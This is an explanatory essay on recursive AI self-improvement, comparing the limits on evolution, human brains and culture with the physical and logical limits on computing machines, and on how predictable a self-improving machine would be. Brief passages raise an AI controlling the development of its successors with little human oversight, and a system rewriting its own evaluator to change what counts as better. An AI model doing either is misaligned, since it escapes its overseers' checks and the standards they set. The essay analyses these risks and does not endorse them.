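# Would a self-improving machine face fewer limits than humans, and could its behaviour be predicted?

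## The question, its history and its terms

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or helps to build its successor, so that it performs better. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, points out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have done this in simple ways for decades, using evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning to improve their performance in response to feedback.

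Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which each improvement also increases the ability to make further improvements. An AI system designs a better one, which then designs one better still. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea stayed abstract until recently, but that the programming, mathematical and research abilities of leading systems now make it plausible. He also argues that "we do not even have clear frameworks" for thinking about how it would turn out.

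A machine that could redesign itself would escape some of the constraints that shaped evolution and human learning, such as the need to fit a brain inside a skull. Other constraints would still apply, as they do to any physical or computing system. The question is which constraints would remain and whether anyone could still predict what the machine would do. These two parts are linked because constraints are a large part of what makes behaviour predictable. A zoologist who knows an animal's body, diet and ancestry can predict a good deal of what it will do tomorrow, and much of that knowledge is about what the animal cannot do.

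### When improvement counts as recursive

A program that revises its answer to a puzzle fifty times by the same rule ends with a better answer but is no better at revising. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) bases two definitions on the same idea. A robot improves itself if, over several rounds, it produces at least one change to its own abilities that later rounds inherit. The improvement is recursive if, in addition, the procedure that produces the changes can rewrite its own stages, later rounds use the rewritten procedure, and this leads to a gain across tasks.

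A rewritten procedure may be worse than the original. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) borrows a distinction from Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and effective when it yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Budgets must be comparable because a system that receives more computing power in every round will look as if it were learning to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence on a scale from adaptation within one task, through lasting gains and inherited changes to the procedure, to a verified gain in the improver itself. Most claims about self-improving AI sit low on this scale. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can keep useful changes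 and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

It is also unclear what "self" refers to, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At an AI company, models write code, people choose the projects, automated tests pass or reject the results, and data centres run the computation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that this whole system may improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself, but warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate such a process. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input into its own production. Its writer, who works at OpenAI, worries about a narrower case, in which AI controls the development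 of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. The difference matters for prediction as well as safety. People involved in the process constrain it and can report on it, so studying a laboratory full of engineers may reveal little about how a machine would behave working alone.

### Selection, learning and redesign

Natural selection works on genes. Mutation and recombination produce variants regardless of what the organism needs, and variants become common or rare depending on how well their carriers survive and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned. Each trial takes an organism's whole life. The process can itself evolve, as mutation rates and sexual reproduction have, but no organism can decide to change it.

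Learning within a life changes the connections in a brain. Reward and error guide much of this learning, and in humans so does judgement, since a person can reject a plan without trying it. The connections are lost when the person dies, but culture passes on part of what they learned through imitation, speech and writing, so human learning has its own form of inheritance. Culture also passes on methods of learning and discovery. Positional notation made arithmetic easier to learn, and controlled experiments made it easier to find things out, so human culture has improved its own means of improvement while the brain has stayed much the same. In a loose sense, people have been doing recursive self-improvement as a group for a long time.

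In deliberate redesign, a designer with some understanding of the system chooses the change. For an AI system, the change may be to the weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), the training procedure, the hardware, or the scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around a language model). An evaluator then determines whether the change is kept. The evaluator may be a test, a human reviewer, or a reward model, which scores the system's output. The successor can inherit everything, including learned skills, as an exact copy. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes such systems by their "mutable scope" (how much of the system can change) and their "loop closure" (how far the system itself sets the tasks, gathers the feedback and commits the updates).

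Real systems mix these processes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes self-modifying programs that keep an archive of variants and test each new one, which resembles selection about as much as design. A deeper difference than speed is that an animal cannot change the fact that it must survive to reproduce, whereas a system that can modify its own evaluator can change what counts as better. A forecaster who knows the original standard may then be unable to predict which changes the system will keep.

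### Good, Vinge and the exchange of 1998

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", a runaway sequence in which machines design ever better machines.

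Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on an assumption about how large each gain is. Recursion is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% better at design, and each later redesign yields half the percentage gain of the one before. The total improvement never passes about 21%. If every redesign yields the full 10%, fifty of them make the machine more than a hundred times better. The time each redesign takes also matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, therefore treats Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvested cognitive work.

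Good also discussed prediction, in a passage that is quoted less often. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that his own theory of how groups of brain cells work together would partly explain its behaviour. Later machines would all be designed by machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On this view, behaviour becomes hard to predict from the second generation onwards. Good also thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which is a reason to doubt his sense of the pace of progress but not his argument about design.

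The comparison with evolution comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator" and a variant is tested only by whether it lives or dies. Humans can simulate the world in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this event the Singularity, a point at which old models fail, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In his account, science-fiction writers had already met it as "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

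The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Vinge drew from it. It concerns speed, and Vinge held that speed alone gives only "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity must start from "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind that he found hard to describe. The opaque wall therefore depends on the less explained of his two notions. A very fast human-like mind would get a great deal done, but it might still think in familiar ways.

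In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. Hanson himself disputed the timing. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) reduced the evolutionary comparison to the claim that faster processors bring faster progress, and raised two facts against it. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over a century without much effect on the rate of progress. The second objection is weaker now, because the computers of 1998 did little research of their own and their speed might matter only past some threshold. The first still has force, and suggests that what people handed down, and the number of people building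 on it, mattered at least as much as speed of thought.

Two other participants disputed the opaque wall, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) reprints the core of both replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected competing agents, if there were several, to behave in some respects as economically rational agents would. His most ambitious argument was that the world should settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each the fullest realisation of some plausible value, because the makers of the first superintelligence can influence what it values and its technology will let it shape the world accordingly. The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions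 about a world with dominant AI. He proposed to begin by ruling out possibilities, using the laws of physics as one guide.

These replies are not equally strong. Physical law reliably rules out some outcomes but leaves an enormous range possible. The argument from economic rationality works only if there are several competitors, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be any. The argument from values works only if the makers instil the values they intend and those values survive every later redesign. Whether they would survive is disputed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro later argued that self-improvement would push very different machines towards similar behaviour, which is close to the opposite of Vinge's conclusion.

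Vinge softened his claim to one about forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and accepted that no intelligence could achieve some clearly stated goals. He also admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. He had even come to think it plausible that a superhuman's self-aware part could be no deeper than a person and draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge's own intuition still favoured the strong claim. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

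### Kinds of limit

The participants in 1998 mentioned many constraints without sorting them. Three kinds need separate names, because redesign affects each differently.

An inherited limit comes from how a system happened to arise, and redesign could remove it. Examples include the size of the skull, the loss of a person's skills at death, and the speed of nerve cells. Good estimated that computers could pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he did not expect this to be enough, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do very many things in parallel.

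A resource limit comes from the supply of computing power, energy, data, money or time for experiments. Better design can make a supply go further but cannot remove the need for it. Bentley raises a limit of this kind in Live Science, arguing that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a harsh version, without claiming it was true, in which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then bring only twice the gain of a thousandfold improvement.

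A formal limit is a proven result in logic or computability theory that holds for every computing system, so no redesign can avoid it. For example, Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, rules out any single method that can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Many particular programs are still easy to analyse. Formal limits apply both to a machine checking its successor and to a person trying to predict the machine.

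Evolution has to test in the world, and on Vinge's account simulation removes that burden. But a simulation is only as good as its match with the world, and checking that match requires experiments, which take time and money. Part of the inherited limit therefore comes back as a different kind of limit, one of resources. The size of that part probably differs a great deal between fields, since a computer can check a mathematical proof by itself but a new drug has to be tested in patients.

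### What it could mean that prediction fails

Vinge's "unknowable" and his later "less understandable" are different claims, and much of the quarrel came from this difference. Something is unpredictable in principle if no predictor with finite data and time could predict it. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, one example is when a single radioactive atom will decay. Something is unpredictable to us if we cannot predict it but a better equipped predictor could. For example, the output of a good pseudo-random number generator looks like noise to anyone without the seed (the number that starts it off), but anyone with it can compute every digit. Something is hard to forecast if estimates are possible but wide, and better data or methods would narrow them, as with next year's oil price.

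Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known, and he explicitly allows that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. That definition is compatible with nearly everything Bostrom and Nielsen wrote, because they were discussing outcomes. One can be unsure of a more capable agent's next action but fairly sure of the outcome, which writers on the subject call Vingean uncertainty. Bostrom's argument from values depends instead on predicting goals, and the dates that Good and Vinge offered were predictions of pace.

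The table sets the senses of failure against the targets. Its cells stay open because definitions cannot fill them.

| What one wants to predict | A question of this type | Unpredictable in principle? | Unpredictable to us? | Hard to forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | Which line of its own code will the machine change next? | open | open | open |
| Outcomes | Will it finish the task, and what else will be different afterwards? | open | open | open |
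| Goals | Will its tenth successor pursue what the first version pursued? | open | open | open |
| Pace of improvement | How long until a successor is twice as good at research? | open | open | open |

An entry in one row does not necessarily apply to the next. A proof that no general method can predict a program's every action would have no bearing on the pace of improvement, and a run of bad forecasts about pace would be very weak evidence about whether engineers can know a system's goals. The columns also need different kinds of evidence. A "yes" under "in principle" requires a theorem or a law of physics, while tests of actual predictors on actual systems are relevant to the other two columns.

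## Limits measured in evolution, brains and human learning

### Why selection is slow

Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, so most that have any effect are harmful, and a useful one may appear long after the need for it has passed. Each intermediate form must also be able to survive and reproduce. A mechanic can leave an engine in pieces while rebuilding it, but fish evolving a better eye must see, feed and breed in every generation. Selection also corrects only the faults that reduce the number of offspring in the conditions a species actually meets, a point Omohundro later used in his account of self-improving machines.

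In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) measures the result of evolution in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and the blue-eyed survive 20% better. Once every individual has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. If children take their eye colour from one parent, the ratio of blue to brown grows by 20% each generation, and blue needs about 25 generations to go from 50% to 99%. In humans that is about six centuries, not counting the time it takes for the blue variant to arise.

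A species can settle many such choices at once, and biologists have argued since the 1950s about how many. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant through a population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts that Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this total equals the information gained. Since a species can survive only so many deaths, it can gain only so many bits. Worden's version of the limit, which he first published in 1995, is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per mating pair. The limit is one bit with four offspring, of which two survive to replace their parents, and three bits with sixteen. All the traits under selection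 share these bits, so the brain gets only some of them.

### MacKay's estimate

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model that gave a very different answer, and he repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In the model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if variation comes from mutation alone, but on the order of the square root of G bits if parents also mix their genes (recombination).

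If G = 10,000 and every bit is random at the start, the average animal has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Killing the lower half leaves survivors who average about 5,040, or 0.8 standard deviations above the old mean, whether or not the animals reproduce sexually. If the survivors copy themselves, the descendants of a few good individuals take over, the differences between animals soon run out, and further gains have to wait for new mutations. If they mix their genes through sex, one parent's good bits can join the other's, much of the spread recovers, and the next cull brings a gain of similar size. With this recombination, a few hundred generations are enough to gain the missing 5,000 bits, which would take 5,000 generations at 1 bit per generation.

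MacKay's rule would give up to 10,000 bits per generation for the human genome, which Worden puts at about 100 million bits for this purpose. Worden thinks this is absurd because the effects of genes do not add up as the model requires. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so one bad gene can cancel the benefit of the good ones, and the parts of an eye are of little use until they fit together. This objection is strong where evolution has to build a new organ, but weaker for traits such as height, which a great many genes each affect slightly. MacKay called his own model crude and assumed only that small changes combine roughly additively.

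Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that does not need MacKay's assumption. They define information as how far selection shifts a population from where mutation and chance alone would have taken it. They measure the strength of selection by C, the average of w log₂ w over the population, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the mean. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average number, C is 1. In effect, the early limits allowed a population to gain at most C bits per generation. The new bound is C times the number of individuals, or twice that if selection acts on both parents.

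A population comes near this higher ceiling only when selection on each gene is weak. When selection is strong, most of it goes into controlling the route a population takes, and little into controlling where it ends up. For example, breeding only from the carriers of one variant spreads it in a single generation, but this means controlling every choice of parent, which would otherwise be left to chance. Hledík and colleagues illustrate the ceiling with an effective human population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, which would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, since selection on some genes was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains.

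The often-repeated figure of one bit per generation therefore applies to particular models and is not a general law. Yudkowsky argued for tight limits in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but added that a small simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result. In a rewritten version of the program, the amount of genetic information that selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues give a formula with the same scaling for large populations in which new mutations are common.

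Evolution has to use reproductive capacity to gain information. The dispute doesn't overturn that, and part of the constraint carries over to software. In a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions by mutation and selection, the natural equivalent is the number of candidates tested, and Hledík and colleagues note that the maximum rate of gain rises in proportion to it. A machine that improved itself by trying random edits would need test runs where animal evolution needs deaths. It could run far more of them, but to avoid the limit it would need some way to tell in advance which edits are worth trying.

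### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best measurements of selection come from a laboratory. In February 1988 Richard Lenski, now at Michigan State University, started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype and put them in identical flasks, with glucose as the scarce food. According to *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015), someone moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day, and freezes the remainder every 75 days, or 500 generations. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold between transfers, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Because the frozen cells stay alive, Lenski's group can measure fitness directly by thawing an ancestor and letting it compete against its descendants in the same flask. They can also restart evolution from any frozen sample.

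All of these populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist of the late 1990s might have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. The gains shrank, as one would expect when the most valuable mutations spread first, but further improvement was still possible even in a constant flask with one kind of sugar. This gives some reason to doubt that a self-improving system must soon hit a ceiling because its task is simple.

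After 15 years, cells in one of the twelve flasks also evolved the ability to eat citrate, which is in the medium to keep the chemistry stable and which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Their descendants took over most of that population. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years no other population had evolved this ability.

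Citrate use could have come from a single very rare mutation, which would be about equally likely to appear in bacteria from any date. If it needed earlier mutations first, only later samples should produce it. In a test published in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted the population many times from samples of different ages. New citrate users evolved only from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve, although it remained rare even in the replays.

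Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, later traced part of the lineage's preparation for using citrate to changes in citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. Further changes in the enzyme then refined the ability. Leon and colleagues add that the lineage had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition from other lineages eased, since a poor first version of a new ability does badly against rivals that are still improving quickly at the old one.

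The citrate replays bear on the dispute about MacKay's model. If the benefits of mutations simply add up, the order in which they arrive does not matter. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* makes the general point that history constrains evolution only where one mutation's benefit depends on the presence of another. The replays are therefore evidence that, for at least one real innovation, Worden was right to doubt that benefits simply add up.

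Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual reading that the long wait shows dependence on a rare history. In earlier experiments with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they had selected directly for growth on citrate, and the trait appeared within about a hundred generations. Both findings can be true. Their result shows that the route is short when selection favours each step along it, which it mostly did not in Lenski's flasks, where glucose arrives every morning. But it also shows that the trait's rarity depends on the conditions as well as the bacteria, so a forecaster who knew only the bacteria would have got the waiting time badly wrong.

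A second set of replays gave the opposite result. For more than 10,000 generations the citrate users shared their flask with a lineage that could not use citrate, and then that lineage died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate users had improved enough to drive it out. They replayed the last stretch twenty times from each of two frozen samples, and the lineage survived every time. It could even reinvade the population that had lost it. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare laboratory accident had probably killed it, though without the frozen samples their first explanation would have looked convincing.

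The rise in fitness was repeated in all twelve populations in Lenski's flasks. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the viruses' history affected which genes changed but not the resulting traits. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving bacteria often acquired the same mutations independently, though many of those mutations helped only cells that already carried certain others. Evolution can repeat itself and still depend on history if most populations acquire the same mutations first.

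*Evolution*, a 2010 paper whose subtitle calls it predictable "like any other science", argues for repetition on a far larger scale. Its examples include the flagellar motor, a rotating tail that bacteria and archaea (another large group of single-celled organisms) evolved separately. Such cases show that some solutions are easy to find from several starting points, but not how many possible solutions no lineage ever found, because those left no fossils. The bacterial evidence suggests that a forecaster can expect fitness to rise under steady selection and can sometimes name the likely traits, but has much less basis for predicting exact mutations or the date of a rare innovation.

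### The brain's budget

A human brain has far more ways to improve what it does than a bacterium, because it can learn within a lifetime instead of relying on natural selection, but its energy supply is fixed. Marcus Raichle and Debra Gusnard estimated in 2002 that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its weight. For someone who consumes 2,000 kilocalories a day, that comes to roughly 20 watts. This is very little by engineering standards, and a single chip of the kind that runs large AI models draws many times as much. But a person cannot double the brain's power by eating more, so nobody can use extra energy to think faster when a problem is urgent.

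Nerve signals are also slow. Hermann von Helmholtz first timed one in 1850, in a frog, at around 30 metres per second. The fastest human fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second and the thinnest at about 1. Electrical signals in a wire travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, more than a million times faster than the fastest nerve, though physics limits computers too. The brain partly compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites Ralph Merkle's estimate that it performs between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ logical operations per second. That range spans a factor of a thousand, which suggests that such estimates are too rough to settle much.

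Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is small. George Miller put its capacity in 1956 at seven items, plus or minus two, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four. The size of an item depends on training. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that experts hold larger chunks than beginners, so a chess master sees a familiar group of pieces as one item where a novice sees several. Practice therefore gets around the limit in one field at a time, and a master who takes up a new subject starts again with small chunks.

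Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Readers can guess most letters in English text from those before them, so each new character adds only about one bit. The typist's output is therefore close to 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates across perception, movement and memory tasks that use different senses and muscles. For comparison, a high-quality video stream carries roughly 8 million bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

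The figure leaves out much of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In a typing task, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder, blinking or twitching does not. That is reasonable for a study of typing, but it makes the figure depend on what the experimenter includes in the task. A person who is typing is also sitting upright, breathing and ignoring the traffic outside, and the figure counts none of the brain activity that controls this.

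The number is also disputed. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reads the same evidence as showing a ceiling below 50 bits per second. His article was published by Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in a higher figure, so his reading deserves some caution. The difference hardly matters here, because even at 50 bits per second the senses take in 20 million times as much information as behaviour puts out.

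The estimate of 10 bits per second bounds how fast one person can act on the world or tell another person something. Treating it as the speed of thinking would be a more serious mistake. A mathematician may sit still for an hour and then write one line. The measured rate for that hour is close to zero, which does not reflect how much work the line took. Software can already produce output faster than a person. If a language model writes 100 tokens a second (a token is a word fragment of about four characters), the arithmetic used for the typist gives about 400 bits per second. Its operator can also run thousands of copies side by side, though the calculation does not measure whether the output is correct.

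### Why skill dies with its owner, and what culture saves

The body has no way to write the brain connections that hold a skill into the DNA of eggs and sperm. The human genome would be too small to store them anyway, since it holds at most about 6 billion bits and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. A pianist's child may inherit long fingers or a good ear but still has to learn to play from scratch.

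Worden argues that over the past two million years, genes have added very little design information to the human brain compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. That period covers perhaps 80,000 generations, and at less than one bit per generation the total would be under 10 kilobytes. The looser bound of Hledík and colleagues allows much more, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it is hard to find any genetic change that would explain the difference between a hunter of 50,000 years ago and an aircraft engineer. The difference is mostly knowledge that the engineer has learned from other people.

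People pass on that knowledge through a narrow channel. A teacher cannot copy a skill into a pupil, but can only speak and demonstrate, at tens of bits per second, while the pupil tries to rebuild something like the original. Much gets lost, especially in skills that the teacher cannot put into words. Each generation also has to repeat the learning, and modern societies keep people in education for fifteen or twenty years before they can add much to what they were taught.

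Writing lets people store far more knowledge than any one of them can read. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* calculates that someone who read two books a week for seventy years would finish 7,280. The most extreme case it found is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000. At 100,000 words a book, even Gladstone would have read about 2 billion words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. Humans learn much more from each word, which is one reason the comparison does not settle who learns better. But because each person can read so little, human knowledge has had to be spread across many people. No single person can hold enough of it to redesign all of it, so progress depends on specialists who partly understand one another.

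### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Some writers on AI risk expect AI training to follow the same course as evolution. Evolution worked for hundreds of millions of years, then produced human minds, whose abilities advanced much faster than selection had managed before. These writers expect a learning process to form inside a model and improve faster than the training that created it, a jump known as the "sharp left turn". Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference.

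Pope argues that humans advanced so quickly because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost at death. An animal takes a vast number of learning steps during its life, but selection then makes only one slight adjustment to the genes of the next generation, and almost everything the animal learned disappears. On his account, culture brought an enormous gain because so much had been lost before. AI developers never set up training to discard learning like this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and the model keeps what it has learned from one step to the next. If there is no comparable store of discarded learning to recover, there is no reason to expect the same jump. Pope accepts that progress could still be fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

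This is a persuasive reply to a specific forecast, but humans were not the first animals to have culture. Songbirds, whales and chimpanzees also pass on learned behaviour, and they had been doing so for a very long time without building anything like a civilisation. Something about the accuracy or scale of human culture, or about language, must also have mattered, and as long as nobody knows what, it is hard to be sure that AI has no counterpart to it.

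There may even be a partial parallel with the takeoff of human culture. A deployed language model can work out a good deal during a long task, but its weights do not change by default, so its discoveries are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them in a file or uses them in later training. Developers now give models notes and memory for this reason. Whether better retention would bring a sudden or a gradual gain depends on those systems and cannot be inferred from the date when human culture took off.

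Pope's objection also doesn't rule out a more limited use of evolution, which is to ask which constraints held back selection and human learning, and whether they apply to software. This doesn't require assuming that AI will develop as the human species did. Vinge's comparison of selection with simulation was partly of this kind. The answers differ by constraint. The entries in the last column of the table depend only on someone being able to copy, edit, pause and speed up the software, not on the software understanding itself well enough to make good edits.

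| Constraint | Evolution | Humans | Software that can be copied, edited, paused and sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Imagination, instruction, trial and error | Deliberate edits, gradient descent or random search; foresight is only as good as the designer's understanding |
| Intermediate steps | Every one must live and reproduce | A person can rehearse a plan before risking it | Broken versions can sit unused, and a backup undoes a bad change |
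| Price of information | Differences in reproduction; estimates run from about 1 bit per generation to hundreds or more | Years of study and practice | Computation, data and tests; cheaper per trial, never free |
| Length of a trial | A generation: under four hours in Lenski's flasks, decades in humans | Seconds for a thought, years for a career | Seconds for a small edit, months for a large training run |
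| Inheritance of learned skill | None through the genes | Partial, through imitation, speech and writing | Exact, if the successor keeps the same weights and code |
| Signal speed | Does not apply | About 1 to 100 metres per second | A large fraction of the speed of light |
| Power | Food that the population can find | About 20 watts per brain | As much as the owner can supply and cool |
| Working memory | Does not apply | About four to seven chunks | Expandable, at a cost in hardware |
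| Rate of output | Does not apply | About 10 bits per second, or up to 50 | Far higher, and it grows with the number of copies |
| Return to an earlier state | Only where someone has kept a freezer | Impossible | Routine, if someone has kept the old version |
| Dependence on earlier steps | Strong for some innovations | Strong: habits, training and institutions | Weaker, since a designer can start afresh, but old code and data still shape what is easy |
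| Need to test against the world | Constant | Frequent, though thought replaces some trials | Remains wherever a simulation is not accurate enough |

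## Limits that physics and logic set for any machine

### Energy, speed and distance

Software that people can copy, edit and speed up still has to run on hardware, and some limits apply to any possible hardware. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why. The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so when a computer resets a memory cell, the difference between a 0 and a 1 must end up in the random movement of nearby molecules, which is heat.

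Present chips use far more energy than this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, at about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Chips have improved since 2023, but by far less than that factor.

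The comparison makes the room for improvement look larger than it is, because an operation involves much more than one erased bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers switches at least hundreds of transistors. Each transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's energy to hold its state reliably, and charging the wires between transistors probably takes more energy than switching the transistors. After adding up these energy requirements, Ho and colleagues estimated that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of five. The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about twenty years.

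Going further would take a different kind of machine. Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in steps that lose none. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. Even such a computer would have to remove its errors, which uses at least Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it discards.

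Electricity is still a fairly small part of the price of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000 in 2023, while the chip sold for $30,000. If a self-improving machine learned to make chips very cheaply, energy would become the main expense, and the limit on energy efficiency would keep the price of each operation from falling much further.

Energy also limits speed. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly.

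No real machine is likely to come near that figure. The memory of Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to clear the errors, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd's figure drops to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its operations are more complicated than Lloyd's, but that accounts for very little of the 10²⁵-fold gap.

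Physical limits mean that growth in hardware must end, but not soon. If each redesign brought a 10% gain, the gains would compound, so a designer would use up the 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency after about 56 redesigns and cross the gap of 10²⁵ after about 600. These limits apply to how many operations a machine can perform. We can infer little from them about how much it can achieve with each operation, because a better algorithm can do the same job with far fewer.

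The speed of light, c, already constrains chip design. A signal needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R, and light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock rate. Signals in a brain are much slower, taking about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres in the fastest nerve fibres. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

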